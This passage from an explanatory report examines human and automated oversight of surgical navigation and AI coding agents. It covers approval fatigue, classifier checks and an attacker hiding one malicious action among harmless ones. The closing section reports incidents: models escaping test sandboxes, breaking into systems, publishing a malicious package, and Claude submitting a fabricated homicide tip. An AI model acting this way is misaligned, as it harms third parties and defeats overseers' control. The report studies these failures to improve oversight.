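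People seem to fail at the two approval tasks for different reasons. In the alignment studies, people knew they were looking for misalignments, and many cases contained one, but they still couldn't tell which alignments were wrong. In the prompt experiment, the danger was written in plain text, but it appeared once among dozens of harmless requests. The missed commands are the clearer case of automation bias as defined earlier, because the evidence was in front of the person. If this reading is right, a sharper picture could help people judge alignments but would do little for prompts they barely read. No experiment has compared the two tasks directly.

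### How much a second reviewer adds

A natural response is to keep both checks, so either the person or the classifier can stop a command. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Readers can calculate the remaining counts from these two figures and the totals.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier missed it | Total |
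|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person missed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together they would have stopped 943 commands. Adding the person therefore raises detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Two checks are statistically independent if knowing whether one caught a command tells you nothing about whether the other did. Independent checks with these success rates would have caught:

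1 − (1 − 0.136) × (1 − 0.890) ≈ 0.905, or 90.5%

In that case, people would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They actually stopped six, or 5.2%, compared with 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught. If each command counts as a separate case, chance alone would produce an association this strong about once in 200 experiments. But Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 116 misses might be repeats of one or two commands, and the result would be less certain.

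The overlap may arise because the person and the classifier both judge the text of the command, so they tend to miss the same commands. The overlap accounted for about ten missed commands, far fewer than the people's low detection rate did. If people had stopped half of the commands that the classifier missed, the combined rate would have been 94.5%.

This calculation combines two separate sets of decisions, so it doesn't show how people would behave when working with a classifier. They might read more carefully if the classifier handled the routine cases and sent them only a few others. They might also read less carefully, assuming it had already dealt with anything dangerous.

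The effect of adding a person also depends on who makes the final decision. If either reviewer can stop an action, adding a person can only increase the number of dangerous actions stopped, though it also adds false alarms. If the person makes the final decision, as in the study of AI advice, they can also overrule a correct warning. A supervisor who can approve a command after the classifier has flagged it can make the same mistake.

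### Approving a plan instead of each action

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts for individual commands.

The 3% is weak evidence of carelessness by itself. If 99% of prompts ask for something harmless, a perfectly careful supervisor would reject only 1%. The experiment with planted commands is better evidence that people miss dangerous ones. The 39% doesn't measure the share of bad plans that people catch, because a user may reject a sound plan if they prefer another design, have changed their mind or forgot to mention a requirement. Nobody has planted a dangerous step in a plan and counted how many people find it.

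Still, the gap suggests that people engage more with plans, perhaps because plans are easier to judge and reject. A plan arrives once, before the work begins, and describes the purpose of the steps in ordinary language, so the supervisor can compare it with what they wanted. A prompt interrupts the work to show one command, which may make sense only to someone who remembers the previous 20. Rejecting a plan also leaves nothing to undo, since the agent hasn't started making changes.

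Approving a plan can't replace approving actions, because the agent may learn something halfway through and do something that wasn't in the plan. In the Gemini CLI case, a supervisor could have read the plan carefully, approved it and still lost the files, because the plan was sensible and the trouble began when a command failed. Reviewing the plan catches a wrong goal or a bad method, but someone or something has to check the result of a command to detect that it failed.

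### Why asking more often can make a system less safe

It seems obvious that sending more actions to a person can only help. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to show how it could do harm. A program called a guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score. It sends the riskier ones to a person and lets the rest run. The person gets tired as the reviews add up, and the probability of catching a dangerous action is:

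r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of reviews so far and C is the number that the person can do reliably. With C = 25, the person catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% of them at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions that he had labelled by hand and chosen to be difficult. The safest guard sends a person an intermediate number of actions to review, because sending too few means the guard itself lets dangerous actions through, while sending too many tires the person, who then approves dangerous actions later in the queue.

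| Reliable reviews (C) | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As Turan makes clear, these results come from assumptions about fatigue, not measurements of people. They also depend on how well the guard chooses which actions to hold back. In the model, every additional prompt gives the person at least a 20% chance of catching a dangerous action in it. If the guard chose at random, the person would therefore always catch fewer dangerous actions, on average, when sent fewer prompts. Sending fewer helps only if the guard mostly holds back harmless actions, so that the dangerous ones reach the person earlier.

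Anthropic's experiment supports the idea that detection falls as prompts accumulate, but it found much lower detection rates than those in Turan's model. In that model, the reviewer's detection rate starts at 100% and never drops below 20%. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% when they were fresh. If those testers are typical, showing people fewer prompts would at best bring detection back to about 17%. For detection to improve further, prompts would also have to become easier to judge, or supervisors would need a stronger reason to read them.

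An attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with C = 25, a cautious guard that sends 88% of routine actions to the person lets the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sends 26% prevents the attack from succeeding until there are about 100 harmless actions. After that, its reviewer also gets tired, and by 250 the two guards do equally badly, so limiting the number of prompts only delays the problem.

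### Automating routine approval

Anthropic holds that a program should review routine actions. It is often comparing this with no review, since 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission checks off. About half of active command-line users have also written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules are broad enough to allow nearly anything.

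According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file edits inside the project go ahead without review because developers can undo them with version control. Most other actions that could do damage go to the classifier, whose first stage is a fast filter that errs towards blocking. In the second stage, the model reasons more carefully about any action the filter flagged before deciding whether to block it. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' real work, the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. That low rate matters because a classifier could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything.

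The second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions let through, from 6.6% to 17%, on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly allowed it to overwrite history shared with colleagues. These cases are probably more relevant to everyday work than the planted commands, but there are only 52 of them, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

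Part of this difficulty is that whether a command, such as a deletion, is acceptable depends on what the user wants. An alignment, by contrast, has a true error, even if the surgical team can't measure it and the acceptable limit varies with the operation. Turan had an AI model judge the 125 actions in three roles, and it called 45 of them safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic role. Human reviewers might disagree more or less than that, but a supervisor who knows what they want has information that a classifier can only infer from what they typed.

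Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety system had flagged in ordinary use. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may have kept manual approval, which could explain part of the difference. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in auto mode, since it reports that business customers who use the mode complete about 25% more code changes. Outside observers such as the programmer Simon Willison accept that approval fatigue is real but want more independent confirmation that the classifier is safe.

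Even so, the evidence points towards automation for routine actions. Careful developers could do several times better than the testers' 13.6% and still fall well short of the classifier's 89%. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. That advice depends on people judging rare and important prompts much better than routine ones, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

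### Redesigning approval so that people can judge

Surgical researchers have focused more on improving the human check. In *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue that surgeons remain legally and ethically responsible for the outcome and so need ways to verify what a system is doing. They note that current robots typically carry out a plan without an independent check of the registration. A surgeon working by hand may notice a small misalignment and compensate, but a robot will put the implant in the wrong place unless someone stops it.

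In the Johns Hopkins experiments, clearer pictures were not enough, so the review discusses other aids: displays that show where in the surgical field the alignment is trustworthy, explanations of an AI's recommendation, and simulations that let a surgeon preview a robot's movement. A system can also give the surgeon more control when its confidence is low. Many of these ideas are at an early stage, and the results with explanations have been discouraging so far.

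Automatic checks of alignment are improving too. The mini-review cites an earlier method that failed in more than 6% of cases. In *Automated quality assurance of rigid brain CT/MR image registration*, a neural network judged whether a CT and an MRI of the brain were properly aligned and was right for 97.56% of the test alignments. The bad alignments in that test were artificial, but the network also flagged all seven real ones that physicians had needed to correct. It passed six of the seven corrected versions. The developers present it as a screening tool and leave the final decision to a clinician. Two three-dimensional scans give a checker more information than an X-ray does, so these results may not carry over to the harder task of checking an alignment based on X-rays.

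A redesigned prompt for a coding agent might state what the command will change, whether anyone can undo the change, and what the affected files or database contain now. In the clinic booking experiment, showing the AI agent the current value helped it far more than a reminder did, but it is unclear whether people would respond the same way. Reviewing routine actions automatically would keep these prompts rare, which Turan's model suggests is important.

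What the prompt shows matters most when a name no longer refers to the system the reader expects. In the earlier example, someone had pointed a test database's name at the live database. A person reading a command to empty the test database would see only the expected name, and so would the classifier. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and most command output from the classifier, so that neither the agent nor text in a malicious file can persuade it to approve something. Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, the classifier sometimes can't tell where the agent got a name. It has since given the classifier some facts about the surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. To stop the command, the person or the classifier would need to see which database the name currently refers to, as read from the system itself.

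## Checking against a known landmark, and how that check is lost

Surgeons can quickly check the navigation display against the patient by putting the tip of the tracked pointer on a landmark they recognise by sight, such as the bridge of the nose or a corner of bone, and seeing whether the cross-hair lands on the same point in the scan. They can see where the tip is on the patient, so their knowledge of its position does not depend on the registration, the camera or the reference frame.

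### How surgeons make the check

In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that navigation errors had led to some deaths and serious injuries. Its *Navigational Accuracy Errors Associated with Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems* (2017) advises surgeons to touch an identifiable landmark with the instrument's tip, compare the tip's real position with the displayed one, and repeat this throughout the operation. If the two disagree and resetting the system doesn't help, the surgeon should stop relying on it. The surgeon can then use new images to confirm where the instrument is, or finish without navigation. The FDA sets no interval between checks, but the losses of accuracy that Stieglitz and colleagues measured suggest checking after draping, after attaching retractors and after opening the skull.

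Some teams check accuracy in fixed steps. *Electromagnetic navigation-guided TOES for parapharyngeal tumors* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes removing tumours through the mouth from a space beside the throat, close to the carotid artery. After registration, the surgeon touches the front of the forehead bone to test the overall alignment, then touches bone right beside the tumour, such as the hard palate, because accuracy can vary from place to place. The surgeon starts to free the tumour only when both checks pass. If an error persists, the team changes to a method without navigation.

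On a smooth surface like the forehead, the display can be 5 mm off sideways and still show the tip resting on bone. A sideways error is easier to see at a corner or a hole, and *Augmented Reality to Compensate for Navigation Inaccuracies* describes using the edge of the opening in the skull or a hole drilled in an earlier operation. A point that the team used for registration is a weak test at the start, because the computer has already fitted the image to it. Wei and colleagues list the middle of the hard palate among their registration points, so touching it again may add little at first, although it would still reveal later movement.

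Natural bone can also be hard to match by eye. *Image-Guided Navigation in Spine Surgery* describes surgeons who put small metal screws into the top and bottom vertebrae of the operating area before the scan. They touch these screws later and find them more reliable landmarks than bone.

### What it catches

According to the FDA, a navigation system cannot immediately detect that the reference frame has moved relative to the patient. The surgeon can detect the movement by touching a known landmark, such as a corner of bone, and checking whether the cross-hair appears on it. If the frame has slipped by 4 mm, the cross-hair appears 4 mm away.

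*The Spine Practice*, a recorded talk for the American Association of Neurological Surgeons, includes such a case. The surgeon J. Patrick Johnson describes an operation by one of his partners in which the frame stood on a pin fixed in the patient's bone. Something bumped the toothed joint between the pin and the frame. The frame turned while the pin stayed in place, and three screws on one side went into the space between two vertebrae. The screws had felt normal going in, but the partner sensed that something was wrong, took an X-ray and replaced them. The patient was not harmed. The team now tapes the joint so that it can't rotate.

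Touching a known point on the bone after the bump would probably have exposed the error before the first screw, but Johnson's account includes no such check. He attributes "probably 90%" of navigation problems to the reference frame, though this is one surgeon's rough estimate.

The best evidence that checking improves results comes from patients with severe spinal curvature. *Real-Time navigation calibration for pedicle screw placement in neurofibromatosis Type 1–associated scoliosis* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 63 operations by one surgeon. The frame was on the pelvis. In 33 patients, the surgeon also put a thin pin into the vertebra about to receive a screw and compared the pin's actual position with its position on the display. The surgeon accepted errors of up to 2 mm and 5 degrees and made small corrections to the screw's path. If the error was larger, the team rechecked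 the frame and the instruments and, if necessary, made a new scan.

Screws broke through the bone far less often with the check, at about 15 breaches per 100 screws compared with 51 without it. These rates differ from the published percentages, which mistakenly divide each group's breaches by the other group's number of screws. The large gap is encouraging, but the patients were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

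### When the landmark agrees and the target is wrong

Suppose a surgeon touches the edge of the opening in the skull with the pointer, and the cross-hair on the screen lands within 1 mm of it. The registration, the frame and the pointer are in order, but the brain may still have sunk, because checking against bone does not reveal brain shift.

A landmark on the brain itself is better. The surgeons in *Intraoperative Computed Tomography, Ultrasound, and Augmented Reality* compare the blood vessels they can see on the brain's surface with the same vessels drawn from the scan, and use ultrasound to check deeper tissue before removing any. Matching the vessels corrects sideways errors but not errors of depth, which is a serious limitation when the brain sinks directly away from the opening.

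Even on rigid bone, checking a landmark close to the reference frame can miss an error. If the frame turns by 2 degrees, a landmark 5 cm away appears 1.7 mm out of place, which is easy to miss by eye, but a target 15 cm away is off by 5.2 mm.

Neighbouring vertebrae cause a different problem because they look alike. *Automatic image registration on intraoperative CBCT compared to Surface Matching registration* reports five cases in which the software matched the vertebra in front of the surgeon to the one next to it in the scan. The tips of the two vertebrae look so similar that touching one could seem to confirm the match. To catch the mistake, someone has to count the vertebrae from a level they are sure of. In a 2019 recall involving electrodes placed deep in the brain, the manufacturer, Medtronic, told users to check several known landmarks before navigating, according to the FDA. Checking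 several points helps catch rotation errors, but it would not help if all of them were on the wrong vertebra.

### How many surgeons check

The main evidence on surgeons' habits is the German survey of 213 surgeons described earlier, in which 42 made no further checks after the initial calibration. Seven surgeons, about 3%, did not check even before a critical step. Only ten doubted that they would quickly notice a malfunction. Bahner-Heyne and colleagues concluded from the survey that hospitals should require these checks instead of leaving them to each surgeon.

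The survey probably makes surgeons' practice look better than it is. The heads of 292 hospital departments received questionnaires to pass on to surgeons experienced with navigation, and 112 hospitals replied. The surgeons also reported their own behaviour, and most people don't like to admit skipping a safety check.

### A drill that stops by itself

Engineers can build in a physical limit in case surgeons fail to notice an error. With navigated control, the team marks a safe working area on the scan before the operation, and the system switches off the drill when its tip reaches the border.

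Luz, Manzey and colleagues (2012), in *Einfluss einer Navigated Control-Unterstützung auf die Qualität des Operationsergebnisses*, analysed an experiment with 14 surgical novices in Leipzig. Each novice twice removed infected bone from behind the ear of an artificial skull, once by hand and once with navigated control. The bone lies next to the facial nerve and a large vein, and sensors recorded injuries to such structures. An expert picked the best of the finished skulls as the standard for how much bone to remove.

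| Average for 14 novices | By hand | Navigated control |
|---|---|---|
| Operations with an injury | 3 | 0 |
| Bone wrongly removed | 1,793 mm³ | 464 mm³ |
| Infected bone left behind | 449 mm³ | 688 mm³ |
| Time | 64 min | 100 min |
| Workload, out of 20 | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| Questions on the patient's anatomy answered correctly, out of 3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The difference between three injuries and none could be chance, but the reduction in wrongly removed bone is large and statistically clear. The novices' heart rates also rose less with navigated control, although they found the work more frustrating. The anatomy questions were one of four measures of situation awareness, or knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next. The other three showed no detectable difference.

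Much of the extra time and frustration came from false stops. The drill often stopped because the camera could no longer detect a marker, and the novices had to look up from the microscope to find out why. Luz and colleagues suspect that the novices sometimes mistook a false stop for a sign that they had reached the border, and left infected bone behind.

The Berlin and Leipzig researchers later tested seven experienced surgeons on the same kind of simulated operation. Their results improved and physical signs of effort fell, but the surgeons again took longer and reported a higher workload. *Impact of image-guided surgery on surgeons' performance*, a review by the same group (Luz, Strauss and Manzey, 2017), distinguishes systems that only provide information from those that intervene. Both kinds seem to make surgery safer. Systems that only inform also tend to reduce time and workload, while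 those that intervene can increase them.

Surgeons still need the landmark check when they use navigated control. The border where the drill should stop exists only in the scan, so the system needs the registration to find it on the patient. If someone bumps the reference frame, the drill will stop in the wrong place, possibly after it has reached the nerve.

### No direct test of wrong guidance

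No published experiment seems to have measured how often practising surgeons notice when a navigation display has been secretly shifted, so the confidence surgeons reported in the German survey is untested.

The pig experiment by Fan and colleagues came close to a proper test, since an outdated scan guided half of the screws. But the surgeon was instructed to follow the display and suspend judgement, so the results show what a wrong display can do when nobody questions it. The false stops in Leipzig were also wrong guidance, but they were accidental and mostly on the side of caution. Researchers could easily run a proper test on artificial skulls by shifting the displayed position 3, 6 or 9 mm partway through, then recording whether the surgeon checks a landmark and how much bone the surgeon has removed by then.

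### Time, trust and access

Checking takes time, and navigation already makes surgeons feel short of it. In the German survey, they reported less effort and frustration with navigation but more mental demand and time pressure. *Image-guided navigation* (Manzey, Röttger and colleagues, 2009), which covers the same survey, attributes the extra pressure to inexperienced users, who may also be least able to tell when the display is wrong. In the study by Li and colleagues, operations with the pin check lasted 34 minutes longer on average. The team calls this difference not significant, but the operating times it reports vary too little to fit that conclusion.

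A long record of success makes the check seem unnecessary. Suppose navigation is dangerously wrong in one operation out of 100. A surgeon then has a better than even chance of 60 good operations in a row, during which every check takes time and finds nothing. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues began with a short record of success. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were always correct, to make the system credible before the wrong ones began. Every radiologist saw these ten, so the experiment can't show how much the early success contributed to the later errors.

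In minimally invasive surgery, the surgeon works through a few small cuts and may see no bone recognisable enough to touch as a landmark. The surgeons in *Power-drill fluoroscopy-controlled technique as an alternative to navigation-assisted pedicle screw placement* instead exposed the back of the spine widely, partly so that they could verify landmarks reliably. Navigation is most useful in minimally invasive operations because so much is hidden. Scans can take the place of landmarks, but they expose the patient to radiation. Stogowski and colleagues, who operate on the upper neck through small openings, made a median of three CT scans per patient and had to weigh that exposure against the gain in accuracy.

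### Loss of skill

A surgeon also needs to know the anatomy well enough to recognise a landmark and to sense, as Johnson's colleague did, that something is wrong. In the German survey, surgeons did not think navigation was weakening their own skills, but they expected it to hold back novices.

The Berlin and Leipzig group tested this concern with 21 medical students. Ten practised the ear operation by hand in five sessions, and 11 practised with navigated control. All then operated without it. Neither group injured anything in the final test, and both had improved about equally in speed, workload and awareness of the anatomy. With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the measured effects were close to zero. The students could see the bone directly while they practised, and the researchers caution that trainees in keyhole surgery might rely more heavily on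 the system.

*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistants*, a 2025 pilot study by Nelson, Kas and colleagues, examined a task closer to keyhole surgery. Twenty-four untrained young adults steered a simulated camera until they could see a target inside a box. Eight were randomly assigned to receive no help, eight to see an outside view of the tool, and eight to receive instructions on which way to move. The researchers simulated the AI and built random errors into both kinds of help, so that the target's angle was typically off by up to about 15 degrees. After four weekly sessions, everyone took a test without help.

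In the test, people who had practised with the outside view moved the tool 1.6 times as far as necessary, compared with 2.8 times for those who had followed instructions. The instruction group also did worse than people who had never had help, though not statistically significantly so. The study found no significant dependence on the AI, but with eight people per group, it would probably have missed a moderate one. If the pattern holds in a larger study, help that shows people where they are would be safer for learning than help that tells them what to do.

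The most worrying result comes from experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

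The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years. The doctors may instead have lost the habit of searching, which could return faster than a lost skill.

Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, regard such declines as consistent with skills fading from disuse. They propose regular "AI-off" assessments, in which trainees make their own diagnosis and plan, then see the AI's recommendation and explain where it might be wrong. The idea comes partly from aviation, where pilots who rely on automation still practise flying by hand. Their article is an editorial and reports no trial of the proposal.

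### Checking an agent's work without asking the agent

A supervisor can check an AI agent's work much as a surgeon checks navigation by touching a known landmark, by looking in the real system for something they already know. In the invented task described at the start, a monthly report left out customers who joined on the last day of the month. The agent says it has fixed the fault and all tests pass. The supervisor knows of a customer who joined on 31 October, so they open the October report themselves and look for the name.

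Some checks are more independent of the agent than others. The following table is inferred from how coding tools work, not from measurements.

| What the supervisor does | Where the evidence comes from | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the agent whether the fix works | The agent's own record | Anything the record has wrong |
| Reruns tests that the agent wrote | The program, on cases the agent chose | Cases the agent did not consider |
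| Runs a test that a colleague wrote earlier | The program, on cases someone else chose | Cases the colleague did not consider |
| Opens the changed file | The disk | Whether the live service uses that file |
| Looks up a known customer in the live report | The live system | Errors that affect only other customers |

A supervisor who checks a correction by opening the changed file is like a surgeon who checks the navigation by touching the skull. The file may contain exactly the right correction while the live service, which customers depend on, still runs last week's version. Checking the live report is closer to touching the brain.

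Each check also has to reach the system independently of the agent. A supervisor who wants to know which database a name refers to can connect separately and query the server's identity, then look for a record that exists only in the live copy. Connecting with the agent's settings file would repeat any error in that file. A colleague's test is useful only if the agent has not edited it, so it is safer to run a copy from before the agent began work.

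In the earlier examples, such checks would have revealed within seconds that Gemini CLI had never created the folder and that an item was missing from the shopping cart. A program could also make these checks. It would add more protection than a second reader of the same command, because people and Anthropic's classifier tended to miss the same dangerous commands.

The pressures that weaken the surgeon's check probably apply here too. After an agent has been right 60 times, looking at the database a 61st time feels like a waste of time. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues also gave tentative signs that people catch fewer errors after a task that went well. An interface that shows only a summary and a check mark gives the supervisor little to check directly, just as a small incision gives the surgeon little anatomy to touch. Software is also harder to check because two programs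 may have no landmark in common, whereas surgeons can rely on features such as the nose in every patient. The supervisor therefore has to know each system well enough to predict what a correct result looks like.

### Does coding with AI weaken the ability to check?

A supervisor may not acquire that knowledge if an agent does the work. Shen and Tamkin tested this in a randomized experiment at Anthropic (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). Fifty-two mostly junior programmers completed short tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and only half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without using AI.

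The AI group learned less on average, scoring 50% against the other group's 67%. The widest gap was on questions about debugging, the skill a supervisor needs most when an agent's work looks right but is wrong. The AI group also did not finish significantly faster.

Participants who asked the assistant to explain ideas, or questioned it about the code it had written, did better on the quiz than those who just handed over the task. But participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions.

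The experiment measured what people learned about a new tool in a single session, so it cannot show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have, as the Polish doctors may have done. The assistant answered questions in a chat window, whereas an agent does more of the work itself and leaves its supervisor with less practice. If practice builds the skill, agents would harm learning more than the assistant did. But the students who trained with navigated control show that people can learn well with a machine's help when they still do the work and see the result for themselves.

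## The TruDi sinus navigation reports and how errors in use come to light

Researchers planted or measured most of the errors described so far. In everyday use, an error becomes known only if someone notices and reports it. The TruDi Navigation System shows how little we can conclude from such reports. Ear, nose and throat surgeons use it to see where their instruments are inside the sinuses, which lie close to the brain and to the carotid arteries that supply it with blood. Reuters' February 2026 investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, examined reports to the FDA and court filings about the system.

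### The reports and the lawsuits

In 2021, when TruDi had been on the market for about three years, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added a machine-learning feature. Until then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, it has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events (harm to a patient in which a device may have played a part). In these reports, at least ten patients were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that the system gave the surgeon the wrong location for the instruments. In one case, fluid from around the brain leaked out of the patient's nose, and in another the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after an injury to a major artery.

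Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had a sinuplasty in June 2022, in which the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. She alleges that TruDi misdirected the surgeon, who injured a carotid artery, and that the resulting clot caused her stroke. Donna Fernihough alleges that one of her carotid arteries burst during a sinuplasty in May 2023. She also claims that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology, and that the surgeon, a consultant to the company, had warned it of unresolved problems. Reuters could not establish whether he gave that warning, and a court order keeps the supporting material confidential. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases can't show how TruDi performed in other hospitals.

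Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It says it sees no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury. Both suits were continuing when Reuters published its investigation, and no court ruling or FDA finding since then seems to have settled whether either did.

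| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The FDA received 8 reports before the feature and at least 100 after it | Recorded |
| At least ten patients were injured | Reported to the FDA, unconfirmed |
| The display misled surgeons about the position of their instruments | Alleged in most of the injury reports |
| The AI contributed to two strokes | Alleged in the lawsuits, denied by the company |
| Acclarent accepted 80% accuracy for some of the technology | Alleged in one lawsuit |
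| The AI feature caused a particular error | Not established |

### What the machine-learning feature did

The feature uses machine learning to recognise parts of the patient's anatomy in the scan. One of its functions, TruPath, then calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon has chosen.

As Acclarent described it, the feature labels the scan and plans a route. The cross-hair showing the instrument's position comes from registration and tracking, which navigation systems had long before machine learning. If the software labelled a thin wall of bone as open space, it could plan a bad route while the cross-hair was in the right place. A registration error of 4 mm would put the cross-hair in the wrong place even if every label was correct.

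Most of the injury reports concern the position of the instruments, so an ordinary registration error could explain them as well as the new feature could. This is an inference from how navigation works, and it doesn't rule out the feature as a cause. A software update can affect more than the feature it adds, and Fernihough alleges that the AI made the whole system less reliable. Reuters reported that AI's role in any of these events is unclear. To determine it, an investigator would need the scan, the registration and the system's log from each operation.

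### Why the reports give no error rate

The number of reports depends on much more than how often the system is wrong. Leaving aside duplicates and mistaken reports:

reports per year = operations per year × error rate × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reported

The FDA received about 2.7 TruDi reports a year before the change and roughly 25 a year in the four years after it, about nine times as many. Any of the four quantities on the right could have grown. For example, if surgeons performed 1,000 TruDi operations a year both before and after the change, reports rose from 2.7 to 25 per 1,000 operations. If operations instead grew from 1,000 to 10,000 a year, reports fell slightly, to 2.5 per 1,000. Reuters doesn't give the number of operations, so either is possible. Surgeons and hospitals may also have become more willing to report problems, especially after patients began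 to sue.

The reports are also weak evidence about individual cases. The FDA cautions that they often lack detail, that it sometimes receives several for one event, and that they are not enough on their own to assign blame. Counts based on them can also be disputed. There were at least 16 reports that the AI in Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise an abnormal rhythm or a pause. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal event. The company declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case, so outsiders have only the unverified reports and the manufacturer's own count to go on.

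Searching for reports that mention AI doesn't solve this problem. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI. Only 115 of them, about 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. But a surgeon who sees a cross-hair in the wrong place can't tell whether an algorithm or a bumped reference frame caused it, and may not mention software at all.

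Still, a ninefold rise is a good reason to investigate. The seller probably knows how many systems it has sold and could estimate how often surgeons use them. Those figures would show whether growing use explains most of the rise.

### What recalls add

A recall, in which a company corrects a product or removes it from use, is firmer evidence than a single report because the company has acknowledged a problem. In an August 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls, according to Reuters. Of those recalls, 43% came less than a year after authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

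These figures are more informative than the TruDi counts because they include a comparison with other devices. They suggest that AI devices often reach hospitals with faults that testing did not find. This is plausible because the FDA doesn't require companies to test most AI devices on patients before selling them. Companies can instead show that a product resembles one already authorised, even if the older product had no AI. But the fault behind a recall may have nothing to do with the AI, and an early recall may mean that a company was quick to look for problems. The researchers also counted recalls of products, so their figures don't measure how often a device misleads a surgeon.

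### How errors by AI agents become known

AI developers keep detailed records of what their agents do, and they have found many of the known incidents in those records. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet (Fortune, 2026). The review found three incidents. In the most serious, a model uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it.

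Anthropic had used an AI agent for that first search, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

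Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. In July it said that Claude seemed to attack real companies because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. A company that reports quickly can get the cause wrong even when it has a complete record of the run, and the FDA receives less than that about most operations.

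The next report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers less severe actions on real websites. These include exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and getting around a fee for data. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It notified each US government agency involved but did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request.

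The best-documented case is a false tip about a murder, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when, on 18 July, it reached a page about an unsolved homicide that had a tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

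Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October by most accounts, or on 8 October by Anthropic's own. The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, only after Anthropic called them. The spam filter prevented harm, but it also removed the most likely way for the police to discover the error.

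OpenAI has also published a series of such reports. Fortune counts six in September, and its later article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) puts the total at 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government learned of it only in September. Google took longer to disclose a case from May, in which its Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test. According to Bot Mutiny, Google disclosed it only after the Wall Street Journal approached the company. Google says the model stopped each time.

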